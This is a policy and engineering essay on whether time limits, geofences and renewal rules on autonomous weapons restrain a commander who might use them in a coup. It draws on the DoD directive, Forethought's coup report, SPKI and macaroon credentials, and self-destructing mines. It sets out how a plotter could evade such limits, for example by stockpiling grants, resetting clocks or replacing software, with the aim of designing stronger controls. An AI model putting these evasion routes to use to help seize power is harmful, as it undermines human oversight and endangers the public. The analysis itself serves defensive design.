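# Whether Expiry Times and Geofences Constrain the Commander Who Sets and Renews Them

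## Time and area limits on autonomous weapons, and the risk from the commander who sets them

An autonomous weapon system uses its own sensors and software to find a target and attack it without manual human control. Drones, crewless boats and ground vehicles can work this way. Armed forces want such weapons partly for places where radio fails. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, describes their expected use in operations where communications are poor or cut off and older systems may not work.

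If a weapon cannot communicate with its headquarters, someone has to authorize its attacks beforehand. American policy allows this. It requires "human judgment" over the use of force, but a separate Congressional Research Service note (2026) explains that a person can exercise all of that judgment when assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself.

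A weapon system's *engagement authority* is its permission to select and attack targets. A commander issues this authority in *grants*. Each grant covers only the systems it names, such as forty particular drones, and sets an expiry time and an area. It usually sets other conditions too, such as what kinds of target the systems may attack and whether they fly home or land where they are when it ends.

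### How a grant ends when nobody can send a signal

An *expiry time* ends a grant without anyone having to transmit a signal. The system carries a clock and a stored time at which the grant ends, and its software compares the two before every attack. After that time, the system may not attack. A commander can also try to end a grant early by recalling the systems, but the commander delegated precisely because signals might not get through. If the link is down, the recall won't arrive, and without an expiry time the permission stays in force.

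A *geofence* limits where a system may attack. It is a boundary stored in the system, which may not attack outside it or, if the boundary surrounds a protected zone, inside it. The software should check the target's position as well as the weapon's own, since a drone just inside the line may carry a missile that reaches well beyond it. A system that leaves the permitted area loses its permission to attack only until it returns, whereas an expiry time ends the permission everywhere at once.

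Both limits depend on instruments, and jamming that cuts the radio link will often disrupt satellite navigation too. The designer therefore has to choose what a system does when it can no longer determine its position. The cautious choice is for it not to attack while its position is in doubt.

Suppose a commander sends drones to attack warships in a strait at 06:00 and authorizes them to attack for twelve hours. The enemy jams the link at 08:00, so when the two governments agree to a ceasefire at 10:00, headquarters cannot order the drones to stop. They stop at 18:00, when the authorization expires, and until then a geofence around the strait keeps them away from the enemy's home port. Without an expiry time, they would keep attacking until they ran out of fuel or munitions.

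The stale order still remained in force for eight hours after the ceasefire began. A six-hour grant would have cut that to two, but it would also have stopped the drones at noon if the war had continued. Software cannot remove this tradeoff. If a force must be able to keep operating through a blackout of length *B*, each grant has to last at least *B*, so an order that goes stale just after the commander issues it can remain in force for at least *B*.

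The limits serve the commander. He wanted the drones to operate only in the strait and for twelve hours, and the geofence and expiry time keep them within those limits when he can no longer contact them. If he had disliked the ceasefire, he could have sent out new drones with a new grant at 10:05. He could also have given any drone that he could still contact, or that was back on the ground, a *renewal*, which is a new grant that lets the same systems continue after the old one expires.

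### Whose intentions the American directive protects

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), issued by the Department of Defense, is the main US rule on autonomous weapons. It requires testing to give sufficient confidence that a system will complete its engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area", and within other relevant constraints, "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If the system cannot do so, it must break off the engagement or get further input from its operator before continuing.

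The sentence sets no maximum duration or geographic boundary, so both depend on the commander's intentions. If a commander wants six hours of attacks in a strait, a drone that attacks in the seventh hour or off the wrong coast fails the standard. If a commander wants six months of attacks in the streets of the capital, a drone that carries them out for six months without leaving the city meets it. The remedy for a system that runs out of time or space also depends on the commander, because the operator whose input lets it continue works for the commander.

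The standard also sets out what engineers and testers must show about a weapon's behaviour. It applies to each engagement, which is much shorter than the period over which a commander keeps authority open. A campaign of any length could be made up of engagements that each finished on time and in the right place.

This follows from the directive's purpose, stated on its first page, of reducing failures that could lead to *unintended* engagements. The same idea governs its other safeguards. Anti-tamper mechanisms guard against interference by "unauthorized parties", and one of the department's ethical principles for AI requires that people be able to switch off deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. A *plotter* is a commander or political leader who uses lawful control over the systems to seize or keep power unlawfully. He is an authorized party and his systems are doing what he intends,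 so there is nothing for these provisions alone to detect.

Two other parts of the directive do apply to the people in charge. One requires whoever authorizes the use of an autonomous weapon to act with appropriate care and within the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. This binds a commander legally and gives subordinates and prosecutors a rule to cite, but the weapon still works if he breaks it. The other requires two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, although the department can waive this review in urgent cases. A modified weapon needs a new review if its intended missions, surroundings or targets differ substantially from those already approved.

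A drone approved for sea battles and then altered for work in a city arguably falls under that rule. But the reviewers approve a type of weapon and do not see each grant, and they all sit in the same department, below the secretary of defense and the president. The review may be of some use against a wayward field commander, but it offers very little protection if the plotter is at the top.

The directive does not apply to mines, the familiar case of a weapon that keeps killing after the people who laid it have left. Experience with mines that have a built-in lifetime therefore comes from other rules.

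### The revision ordered in June 2026

This describes the January 2023 text, which may no longer be in force. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the secretary of defense) 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required a review every year after that. In mid-August, the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Directives*, still carried the version of 25 January 2023. No report of a new version seems to have appeared by early December. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a new text without publicizing it, so it is unclear whether the sentence on time and area is still in the directive.

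Under the memorandum, the update is to ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum's definition of the chain of command includes the pursuit of "a lawful objective", so an order to overthrow the constitution falls outside it on paper. The memorandum does not settle who decides at the time whether an objective is still lawful.

Another clause requires the government to ensure that no company can block, disable or materially modify an AI system on which the armed forces depend without federal knowledge and approval. This is a bigger problem for anyone designing limits, because the manufacturer is poorly placed to maintain one against the government's wishes. The clause names only commercial entities and adversaries, not courts or legislatures.

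Public criticism of the rewrite has mostly been about accidents. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the secretary on 12 June to ask for information on any revision that would compress testing or curtail the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). In the letter, which DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* quotes at length, he credits the existing directive with keeping autonomous weapons "geographically delimited in use". This is generous, since the area is whatever the commander intends. He lists friendly fire, civilian deaths and foreign manipulation of hastily fielded systems, which are serious harms that a careless rewrite could make more likely. But he wants to protect the commander's judgment, much as the directive does. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous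 Weapons Rules* indicates that Congress may yet put some rules into statute.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have been discussing these weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems keeps a running draft, the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025). All its wording is provisional until the group agrees on the whole, and the version of 18 December 2025 leaves open what kind of instrument it will become. The group had already taken a position on duration and area in its 2023 report. According to the summary in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group said that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations.

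That goes further than the American sentence because it calls for a limit in itself, while the directive requires only conformity with what the commander wants. But the duty falls on the state, which limits its own weapons through orders from the top of its chain of command, and a plotter might be among the people giving those orders.

Any such text is also some way from having legal force. The chair of the expert group, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told Reuters (2026) in March that technology would overtake the talks if states waited. At the convention's review conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, the parties failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The convention works by consensus, and Jurist reported that the United States and Russia were among those opposed. Campaigners counted 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating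 one. The expert group instead received two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. The choice between a binding protocol and a voluntary framework will be made afterwards.

Even a binding protocol might not apply to a seizure of power. The convention covers wars between states and, for states that accepted a 2001 amendment, civil wars. It does not cover riots and internal disturbances, and a seizure of power may well look like one of those while its outcome is undecided.

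### When no soldier is left to refuse

The risk discussed so far is that a machine keeps operating after its commander would have stopped it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a different one. The report, published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, notes that even dictators need people to carry rifles and staff checkpoints, and that any of those people can refuse. AI systems that fully replace soldiers would remove that dependence. The report uses the term "singular loyalty" for a workforce of machines that follows the orders of one person or a small group.

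Nobody needs to plan this as a coup from the start. In one of the authors' scenarios, military officials hurry to buy AI-controlled robots as tension with a rival power rises. The head of state insists that the robots must obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but no one settles which comes first when the two conflict. The robots will then carry out some illegal orders. The plotter would not need the whole army either. The authors note that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

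Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a shorter piece from 2026, gives a recent example of people refusing orders. During South Korea's constitutional crisis of 2024, various commanders did so and probably prevented something worse. An order to a battalion lasts only as long as the battalion goes along with it, and hundreds of people can stop obeying at any time without asking permission. With autonomous weapons, the expiry time and the geofence are the limits that remain, and the person who sets them is the same person the soldiers might have refused.

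A commander could turn autonomous weapons on his own country with less advanced AI than the 2025 report considers. The report is about AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, and it states that all its risk factors depend on systems much more advanced than those available at the time. A commander willing to attack his own country would need only enough weapons that can select and attack targets without a crew. However, people still arm, fuel, launch and repair these weapons, and they can refuse too. Their refusal probably limits him more when the weapons have short endurance. The expiry time therefore matters far more for a crewless vessel that stays out for weeks than for a drone that flies for forty minutes and returns to human hands many times a day.

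The reasoning behind both limits also does not hold for the plotter, whose situation differs from that of the commander in the strait. An expiry time is useful when the link is down. A plotter at home has his weapons close by and his link up, or can walk over to them, so he can renew every grant an hour before it ends.

*Residual time* is the longest time the systems can go on attacking after everyone outside the plotter's circle has withdrawn consent. If the plotter cannot renew grants alone, residual time is at most the time left on those already issued, so a twelve-hour grant allows twelve hours at worst. If he can renew them alone, the expiry time does not limit residual time, and only fuel, ammunition and wear do. Coups are often decided within hours or days, so even a limited residual time may be long enough to win one. A limit could still prevent *lock-in*, a seizure of power that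 has become hard to reverse because the plotter can keep using force.

Forethought's policy piece suggests three measures to make autonomous weapons harder to use against domestic opposition: geofencing, multi-party authorization, and a limit on how much autonomous force any one human can command. Multi-party authorization would require more than one person to consent to a use of the weapons. The limit on command follows up the 2025 report's advice that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The piece gives these measures in a parenthesis, as examples of what more people should work on, and does not specify who would draw the geofence or who the other parties would be. It adds that US rules on these weapons rest on a directive that the department could rescind at any time.

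Current American plans for organizing these forces seem to conflict with the last suggestion. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a one-page memo of 30 November that sets out the schedule for a new Autonomous Warfare Command. The command is to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under a single four-star headquarters, with a first operating capability by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs authorization from Congress, but the memo's signatories wrote that without legislation the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The mission in the memo is largely about building and sustaining uncrewed forces, and the article leaves open whether the new commander would issue engagement authority, so the plan does not establish that one officer would control every armed drone. Still, a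 cap on autonomous force per person would have to be written into such a command while its powers are under discussion.

Forethought concedes that all three ideas have a drawback. Safeguards may slow the adoption of AI, and a democracy also has to survive its foreign enemies. A unit that is cut off in a legitimate war and has to wait for a second signature may lose the battle. A harder difficulty, which the 2025 report acknowledges, is that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. The report's answer is partly that some safeguards can't be removed by one person, and partly that a leader who never sees a clear opening may never try.

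The first half of that answer is the relevant part for expiry times and geofences. A geofence does not constrain a commander who can redraw it, and requiring a second signature constrains him only slightly if he can dismiss the officer who signs. A cap on his forces works if he cannot raise it. Which powers over a grant must someone else hold before its limits bind the commander, and how much residual time would a plotter still have even then?

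## List who can set, load, renew and override each limit

To judge whether an expiry time or a geofence binds a commander, a designer should first list every power to change it and who holds each one. Many of these powers are clerical or technical, but a limit can fail through them as easily as through the powers of senior officers. For example, a rule that forbids a colonel to lengthen a grant achieves little if the sergeant who sets the drones' clocks takes orders from that colonel.

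In an invented example, a colonel has 40 armed drones, which fly in relays from automatic charging stations, so flat batteries never end a mission. He issues 24-hour grants, each covering a circle with a radius of 10 km. His staff load the grants into the drones. A maintenance unit under his command sets the clocks and updates the software. A general can dismiss the colonel but does not see the grants.

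| Power | What its holder can do to a limit | Holder in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Set | Choose the expiry time and the boundary | The colonel |
| Approve | Stop a grant before it takes effect | Nobody |
| Load | Enter the limits into the drones, correctly or not | The colonel's staff |
| Keep the clock | Determine what time the drones use | The maintenance unit |
| Renew | Issue a new grant when the old one expires | The colonel |
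| Override | Make a drone disregard a limit | The colonel |
| Replace software | Change the program that checks the limits | The maintenance unit |
| Appoint or dismiss | Choose who does any of the above | The colonel, for his own people; the general, for the colonel |

The clock is on the list because every expiry time depends on it. If someone sets the clock back by a day, a 24-hour grant lasts 48 hours. A geofence also depends on whoever supplies the maps and position readings. Whoever holds an override can bypass the controls in every other row, though designers may have a decent reason to include one, such as to keep a grant from expiring during a battle. The power to appoint and dismiss is nearly as strong. A colonel who can't set the clocks but can replace the person who does will still get the settings he wants, though it may take him a day longer.

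The test is whether the commander and everyone he can order, appoint or dismiss could together undo the limit without outside help. The colonel can get around an expiry time by writing a longer grant and having it loaded, renewing the old grant, having the clocks set back, using the override, or having the software changed. The limit binds him only if each of these five routes requires someone outside that group.

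These limits constrain the colonel only if every way around them is closed. Suppose the army requires a judge to countersign every renewal. The colonel can still make the original grant longer, and his maintenance unit can still remove the software's check for the judge's signature.

The result also depends on which commander the designer tests. If the general's own unit takes over the software, the clocks and the override, and no grant works without the general's signature, the limit constrains the colonel but not the general, who commands everybody on the list. The designer must therefore repeat the test for each person up the chain of command, ending with the head of government. The list should also record who can do each thing in practice, because a manufacturer's field engineer may have software access that no regulation mentions.

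Existing proposals for authority given in advance fill in some of these rows. In *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023), the philosopher and cognitive scientist S. Kate Devitt suggests an "advance control directive", based on the advance care directive in which patients decide what treatment they want once they can no longer speak for themselves. A commander works out with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts what the machines may do while they are out of contact, then signs the directive. Higher commanders have to understand it and accept ultimate responsibility.

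In Devitt's case study, Australia, the government and the military choose the weapons and their operating parameters before deployment, and the government must approve the deployment itself. Part of the power to set and approve therefore lies above the field commander. But Devitt is concerned with who answers for the harm that a machine does. The nine suggested headings for a directive include the permitted missions, the lines of responsibility and the records for later review, but none covers who may extend or replace the directive, so signing one might not constrain a plotter.

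### Why a limit does not bind the person who issues it

Thomas Hobbes set out the basic difficulty in *Of Civill Lawes*, chapter 26 of *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that a sovereign is not subject to the civil law, because he can make and repeal laws and so can repeal any that trouble him. Hobbes wrote that "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound", and held that the sovereign is free even before he repeals a law, since anyone who can be free when he likes is free already.

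A colonel has less power than a sovereign, but the same reasoning applies to any limit he can lift himself. His 24-hour grant restrains the drone operators, who can't issue another, but he can extend it to 48 hours whenever he wants.

Spinoza thought that a king could bind himself. The political theorist Jon Elster quotes the passage at the start of the chapter on constitutions in *Ulysses Unbound* (Elster, 2000). Spinoza wrote that the fundamental laws are the king's permanent decrees, so his ministers obey him when they refuse a later command that contradicts those laws. He compared the ministers to the crew of Ulysses, who had orders to keep him tied to the mast while the Sirens sang and ignored his threats until the ship was past. This works only because other people are present and refuse the later command. The ropes would not have held Ulysses if he had been able to reach the knot,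 or if the crew had obeyed his latest order.

Writers on constitutions have long used the Ulysses story, and Elster did much to spread it. He later came to think that constitutions mostly bind others, with one group or generation writing limits that restrain its opponents or successors. According to *Constitutions and Constitutionalism*, it is widely acknowledged, "even by Elster himself", that the parable explains little about how democratic constitutions begin, survive or work. That leaves the practical question Levinson (2011) asks in *Parchment and Politics* of what could serve as Ulysses' ropes for a whole political community. For a drone force, the answer has to be some set of powers from the table that the commander does not hold.

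The drones themselves might take the part of the crew. Hobbes's argument depends on the person who binds himself being able to release himself, and a machine can remove that ability. A bank manager who closes a vault with a time lock cannot open it before morning, even though he set the lock himself. Similarly, the colonel could load a rule that, for the next 30 days, makes his drones reject any grant longer than 24 hours. If nobody under him could change the software or the clocks, he would have bound himself, at least with respect to those 40 drones.

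An honest commander might load a rule that restrains him, but a plotter won't, so somebody else has to load it before he takes command, or at least before he starts to plot. This design follows Elster's later view, with a legislature or an earlier government setting the limit on the present commander.

### How computer systems hand permissions down

Computer scientists have built the same asymmetry into systems that pass permissions from one user to another. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison 1999) describes one example, SPKI, a scheme for signed digital certificates. A certificate gives the holder of a particular cryptographic key permission to do something, and it can carry a start date and an end date. A yes-or-no entry in the certificate determines whether the holder may pass on the permission "or some subset of it", and the holder can never pass on more.

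Ellison illustrates the scheme with a firewall, a device that controls outside access to a Defense Department network. The firewall stores a single entry, which gives the secretary of defense the right to delegate all access. The secretary issues certificates to subordinates, who issue certificates to their own subordinates. At the bottom of the chain, an enlisted man receives permission to use one kind of connection, with no right to pass it on.

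The same arrangement would suit grants of engagement authority. If a permission passes through several issuers, who allow expiry times *e*₀, *e*₁, …, *e*ₖ and areas *A*₀, *A*₁, …, *A*ₖ, then it ends at the earliest of the times and covers only the ground that all the areas share:

*e* = min(*e*₀, *e*₁, …, *e*ₖ)  and  *A* = *A*₀ ∩ *A*₁ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₖ

If a general's grant runs until Friday, a colonel who writes "Sunday" on the grant below it gains nothing.

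Macaroons, a kind of credential for online services, enforce the narrowing with cryptography. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced them in *Macaroons* (2014). The service that guards the data holds a secret root key *K*. It feeds the key and an identifier into HMAC, a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse, and the output *s*₀ is the credential's signature. Anyone who holds the credential can add a restriction by feeding the current signature and the new restriction into the same function:

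*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)  and  *s*ᵢ = HMAC(*s*ᵢ₋₁, restriction *i*)

The new signature replaces the old one. The next holder sees all the restrictions but only the latest signature, and cannot derive an earlier one from it, so he can add restrictions but not remove them. In an example from Birgisson and colleagues, an online forum has access to blocks 100 to 500 of a data store until 8 May. The forum gives one user access to block 235 only, until 1 May and from a single network address.

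None of this restrains whoever is at the root. The service can use its key to write a new credential with any dates it likes, and the secretary can sign a new certificate for the enlisted man. The firewall stores the single entry that names the secretary in its own memory, and SPKI treats such an entry as coming from the machine's owner. Whoever can edit that entry therefore ranks above the secretary and can put another name there. In a drone, that is the person who can replace the software, so a technical unit may matter more than the officer who signs the grants.

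Two details of SPKI show how one person can get around a separation of powers. Its designers considered barring people who may delegate a permission from using it themselves, but dropped the idea because a delegator could create a second key for himself and delegate to that. An army has the same problem if it bars the officer who issues grants from operating the drones but lets him pick the operator. SPKI also allows one party to issue a certificate and another to confirm that it is still valid, but the issuer chooses the confirming party. Requiring approval likewise does little to constrain a commander who can choose his own approver.

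In the basic version of macaroons, only a party that holds the root key can check a grant, so each drone would have to carry the key used to write grants. The public-key variant that Birgisson and colleagues also outline would suit weapons better, because a drone could check a grant without holding the key needed to write one.

### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

US nuclear weapons follow the same pattern. A permissive action link is a lock built into a weapon that keeps it from arming until someone enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered these locks in 1962 for American nuclear weapons in Europe, many of which stood on allied bases. The crews had the weapons and knew how to use them, so without the locks a rogue officer or an ally who seized a base might have been able to fire one. With the locks, the crews also need codes from higher up the chain of command.

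No equivalent limit applies to the president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. US law does not require anyone else to agree. The officers who receive the order check that it came from the president. They should refuse a plainly illegal order, but the lock does not enforce that duty, because it opens for the right code whatever the reason for the order. The president can also dismiss the secretary of defense and relieve the generals.

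The locks took a power away from the crews and left the president's untouched, as intended. They are a good design for that purpose but would be a poor model for restraining the person who gives the order.

Nuclear weapons with coded locks differ from drones in what happens when they are cut off from headquarters. A locked weapon stays safe because it can't be used until permission arrives, but a drone with a grant already has its permission and can still attack until the grant expires.

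### What a self-imposed limit can still do

A limit that the commander can lift still has some value. Each renewal takes effort, which slows a plotter down. It also leaves a record and gives subordinates a chance to refuse. This is a good argument when the soldiers are human, because a general who has to renew an illegal order every morning needs people willing to pass it on each time, and one of them may have changed his mind since the last renewal.

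Machines weaken the argument at each point. The delay depends on how much human work a renewal takes. Daily renewal is a nuisance if the colonel has to send technicians to connect a cable to each of 40 drones, and it gets harder as he loses support. But if he can transmit a grant to all of them from his desk, renewal takes a minute, and he could have a computer do it automatically.

A record is useful to the extent that someone outside the commander's control receives it in time. Devitt proposes that a system log its actions while out of contact and send the log to the commander when communications resume. That is sensible if the commander wants to check the machine's behavior, but a commander who is under suspicion already knows what happened and might want to delete the log. Even a copy sent to an outside body may do little more than help prosecutors after a failed coup, although officers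 who expect a trial may be less willing to take part.

The opportunity to refuse is reduced the most, because a drone checks that a grant is valid and then acts on it. As Devitt notes, such a system will not be capable of changing its mind about what it has agreed to. Only the ground crews and whoever loads the grants can still refuse, and the colonel's charging stations have already removed the need for some of these people. The table should therefore also show the smallest number of people who must act for a renewal to succeed. If that number is one, no one else has a chance to refuse. Rules that require two people raise the number, though two loyal aides can satisfy them.

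Short grants help constrain a commander who can renew them only if he loses that ability, because someone arrests him, his staff desert him or a technician locks him out. The grants he has already issued then expire as they would for an honest commander who has lost his radio link, so their length determines how long they remain valid.

### Forty drones and residual time

Suppose the colonel decides to use his 40 drones against his own government. His current grant covers 24 hours and a circle of 10 km radius. In this hypothetical case, he has four ways to extend its time or area.

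The commander can extend a grant by writing 240 hours in place of 24, or by issuing a new one each morning for ten days. He can also widen the circle from a radius of 10 km to 30 km, which increases its area ninefold, from 314 to about 2,830 square kilometres. The same 40 drones are then spread more thinly, with one for every 71 square kilometres instead of one for every 8, but he has more targets to choose from, which may now include the capital as well as an army base.

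The last way is to stockpile grants. On the first morning, the commander signs ten 24-hour grants, dates each to begin when the previous one ends, and has them all loaded at once. An inspector who checked the grants one by one would find none longer than 24 hours, although together they cover ten days.

Extending, chaining and stockpiling grants all give the colonel ten days if nobody interferes, but the results differ if somebody does. Suppose the first grant starts at 06:00 on Monday. At noon on Tuesday, 30 hours later, his staff stop obeying him, and nobody still loyal to him can issue or load a grant.

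| What the colonel did | Longest single grant | Time authorized if nobody interferes | Time left at noon on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended one grant | 240 hours | 240 hours | 210 hours |
| Chained daily grants | 24 hours | 240 hours | 18 hours |
| Stockpiled ten grants | 24 hours | 240 hours | 210 hours |

With daily grants, the drones stop attacking at 06:00 on Wednesday. In the other two cases, they can continue until Thursday of the following week, long after the colonel has lost his staff and perhaps been detained.

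The last column leads to an exact definition of residual time. Let *t* be the moment at which everyone outside the plotter's circle has withdrawn consent. Let *e*(*t*) be the latest expiry time among the grants that are in the drones at that moment or that the circle can still load. The drones can go on attacking for *e*(*t*) − *t*, and residual time is the largest value this can take:

*R* = max over *t* of [*e*(*t*) − *t*]

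The definition uses the largest value because the designer can't choose when people will turn against the plotter. The 18 hours in the table depended partly on when the staff happened to desert the colonel. If they had deserted just after he renewed a grant, the drones would have had 24 hours left, so *R* is 24 hours for daily grants. For *n* grants of *d* hours each, loaded together, *R* is *n* × *d*, which is 240 hours here. A signed grant that is still on a memory stick also counts if somebody in the circle can load it. While the colonel's staff stay loyal and load whatever he issues, there is no latest expiry time, so the grants don't limit *R*.

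The definition makes the pessimistic assumption that no message cancelling the grants gets through, because the plotter may control the radio link. Early certificate systems had a similar weakness. The issuer cancelled a certificate by sending out a new list of cancelled ones, and Ellison points out that an adversary could keep a cancelled certificate in use by stopping the new list from arriving. SPKI therefore requires that such lists carry dates and that a new list not take effect before the current one expires.

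The issuer chooses the interval between lists by deciding how long to let the world "act on a statement you know to be false". The calculation assumes the worst case, in which the issuer has just sent out the old statement and cannot replace it until it expires. The same reasoning applies to residual time. Ellison expects businesses to set the interval by weighing expected monetary losses, but a weapons designer has to consider what 40 armed drones could do to a city in that time.

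Residual time also has a minimum. SPKI avoids the delay with a one-time check, in which the user asks online whether the certificate is still good and receives an answer valid only for that use. A drone without a radio link cannot make this check, so *R* can never be shorter than the longest blackout the force must be able to fight through, however carefully the army divides the powers. Dividing them can stop *R* from growing far beyond that minimum.

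### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

Someone could fill in the table for the new American command for uncrewed forces before the powers exist. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, counts it as the military's twelfth combatant command. Combatant commands normally use forces in operations, while the army, navy and other services recruit, train and equip them. Some rows would therefore name different people, because the officer who would issue a grant is usually not the one who buys and maintains the drone's software.

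The plan may narrow that gap. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command with "service-like authorities" and spoke of fusing "procurement with operations at scale". The aim is to adapt drones quickly to what happens in combat, which Hegseth presents as a lesson from Ukraine. A force that waits months for a software change may well lose to one that doesn't. But if the new commander could both issue engagement authority and replace the software that checks it, he could undo any expiry time or geofence that depended on that software.

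It is too early to know whether he will hold either power. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service is also to set up its own component command, and the software and the loading of grants could stay there. Funding is also uncertain, because the start-up money is to come from a budget bill that may not pass, according to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026).

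Officials are to confer with Congress on the proposed acquisition and service-like authorities by 31 December 2026, according to the memo that Vincent obtained, and the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. Members of Congress could ask before then which office would sign grants, which would load them, who would control the clocks and the software, and who could dismiss the people doing each job.

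Keeping those jobs in separate commands could restrain the new four-star commander. It would restrain the secretary of defense or the president much less, since the component commands answer to them too.

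## Fix a maximum duration that the commander cannot change

The colonel could extend a 24-hour grant to 240 hours because his drones accepted any expiry time he wrote. A *fixed maximum* is a limit on duration, area or number of systems, and the commander who issues grants cannot change it. Restricting total duration takes more than one limit, because a commander who cannot write a long grant can still write many short ones.

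### A maximum for each grant

If no grant may last longer than *D* hours, a drone works out the end of a grant that starts at time *s* as

*e* = min(written expiry time, *s* + *D*)

If *D* is 24 hours, the colonel's drones will stop after 24 hours even if he writes "240 hours". This is the same rule that applies to a permission that passes through several issuers, with one more limit set by someone outside his unit.

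Armies already use weapons with a fixed maximum duration. Artillery, aircraft and trucks can scatter small mines over a wide area, and the American versions destroy themselves after a set time. *FM 20-32 Mine Countermine Operations*, a US Army field manual from the late 1990s, lists the settings. Mines delivered by artillery shell last either 4 or 48 hours. The factory sets the timer, and nobody can change it afterwards. Every mine in a shell has the same setting, according to the National Academies. For two other systems, Gator and Volcano, soldiers choose in the field between 4 hours, 48 hours and 15 days, but they cannot set a mine to last longer than 15 days.

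An artillery commander can still pick the longer-lasting shell, but the army restricts that choice too. According to the manual, guns carry 4-hour shells as part of their normal load, while an ammunition supply point issues 48-hour shells one mission at a time. A battalion-sized force may receive authority to lay mines that last up to 48 hours, but authority to lay longer-lasting mines cannot be delegated below a brigade. A drone force could copy both restrictions by letting a colonel issue six-hour grants and reserving 24-hour grants for a general.

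Website certificates are a second working example. A browser checks a site's certificate to confirm that the site is real, and the companies that issue certificates used to sell them for years at a time. In 2019 Google proposed a maximum of about 13 months to the CA/Browser Forum, where issuers and browser makers agree on rules, but most of the issuers voted against it. Apple then announced that its devices would reject any certificate issued from September 2020 with a life of more than 398 days, and Google and Mozilla did the same. The issuers had to comply because nobody buys a certificate that browsers reject. In April 2025 the forum adopted Apple's proposal to shorten the maximum further. It fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026 and will fall to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and 47 days on 15 March 2029.

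A site with a 47-day certificate can stay online for decades if its owner keeps renewing the certificate. The colonel can likewise authorize a full year by renewing a 24-hour grant every day. A maximum per grant therefore limits the total duration only once he can no longer renew.

### A cap on the total

A *cumulative cap* is a fixed maximum on the total time authorized over a period, however many grants it is divided into. Take a cap of 72 hours in any 14 days. If *u*(*s*) is 1 whenever a grant is in force and 0 otherwise, the drone has to check that at every moment *t*, measured in hours,

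∫ *u*(*s*) d*s* from *t* − 336 to *t*  ≤  72

The colonel can now issue three 24-hour grants in a row, but his drones will reject a fourth until the fifteenth day, 11 days after the third expires. Over a long period, he can have them authorized about 21% of the time, or at most 79 days in a year instead of 365.

The word "any" matters because, if the cap applied to calendar fortnights, the commander could use the last three days of one and the first three of the next, for 144 hours without a break. American rules for truck drivers use a moving window for similar reasons. Many drivers may not drive after 70 hours on duty in any eight consecutive days, and a recorder connected to the engine logs the driving time, so an employer in a hurry cannot hide it simply by losing paper records.

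Some weapons have a simpler cap, a limit on the number of restarts. The US Army's MOPMS is a box that throws out 21 mines, which destroy themselves after four hours unless a soldier restarts the timer by remote control. *FM 20-32 Mine Countermine Operations* says the timer can be restarted three times, for a total of about 13 hours. The mines begin to destroy themselves after 3 hours and 12 minutes, so the manual tells soldiers to restart them within three hours, and 3 + 3 + 3 + 4 = 13. The Federation of American Scientists gives 16 hours, which is four full periods, but its own description warns that a late restart loses some of the mines, so 13 is the better figure.

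A designer who borrows this idea needs to know where the count is stored. If the remote control stores it, the soldier may be able to get around the limit by fetching another remote, which wouldn't work if each weapon stored its own count. The count also has to survive from one mission to the next, because the colonel can recharge his drones, whereas a unit that wants its minefield to last longer than 13 hours has to carry up a new box.

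Kerberos, a system that many offices use to log staff in to network services, sets a final date instead. It issues a user a digital ticket marked with an expiry time and the latest time to which anyone can renew it. The defaults on Windows networks are 10 hours and 7 days. Before the ticket expires, the user's computer sends it to a central server, which replaces it with one that expires later, but never after the final date. The server can also refuse, for instance if someone has reported the ticket stolen. After seven days the user has to log in again with a password, which starts another seven days. The final date therefore forces a new check of the user's identity, but it would not restrain the colonel if his own staff carried out the check.

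A moving cap has a similar gap. Suppose the colonel keeps a few loyal people who can load grants after everyone else has turned against him. His drones attack for 72 hours, stop for 11 days and can then attack for another 72 hours. By the earlier definition, his residual time is still unlimited. The pause may come too late to stop a coup, though it would give opponents time to reverse it. Residual time is limited only if the allowance does not refill on its own. If each drone gets 72 hours and then needs someone outside the colonel's command to add more, residual time cannot exceed 72 hours.

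### Grants kept in reserve

A commander can get around much of this by stockpiling grants. With a 24-hour maximum and a moving cap, the colonel could load 78 daily grants in one morning, three for each fortnight of the coming year. Each grant would be within the maximum, and the total would never exceed the cap. If the police arrested him that afternoon, his drones would still become active every second week.

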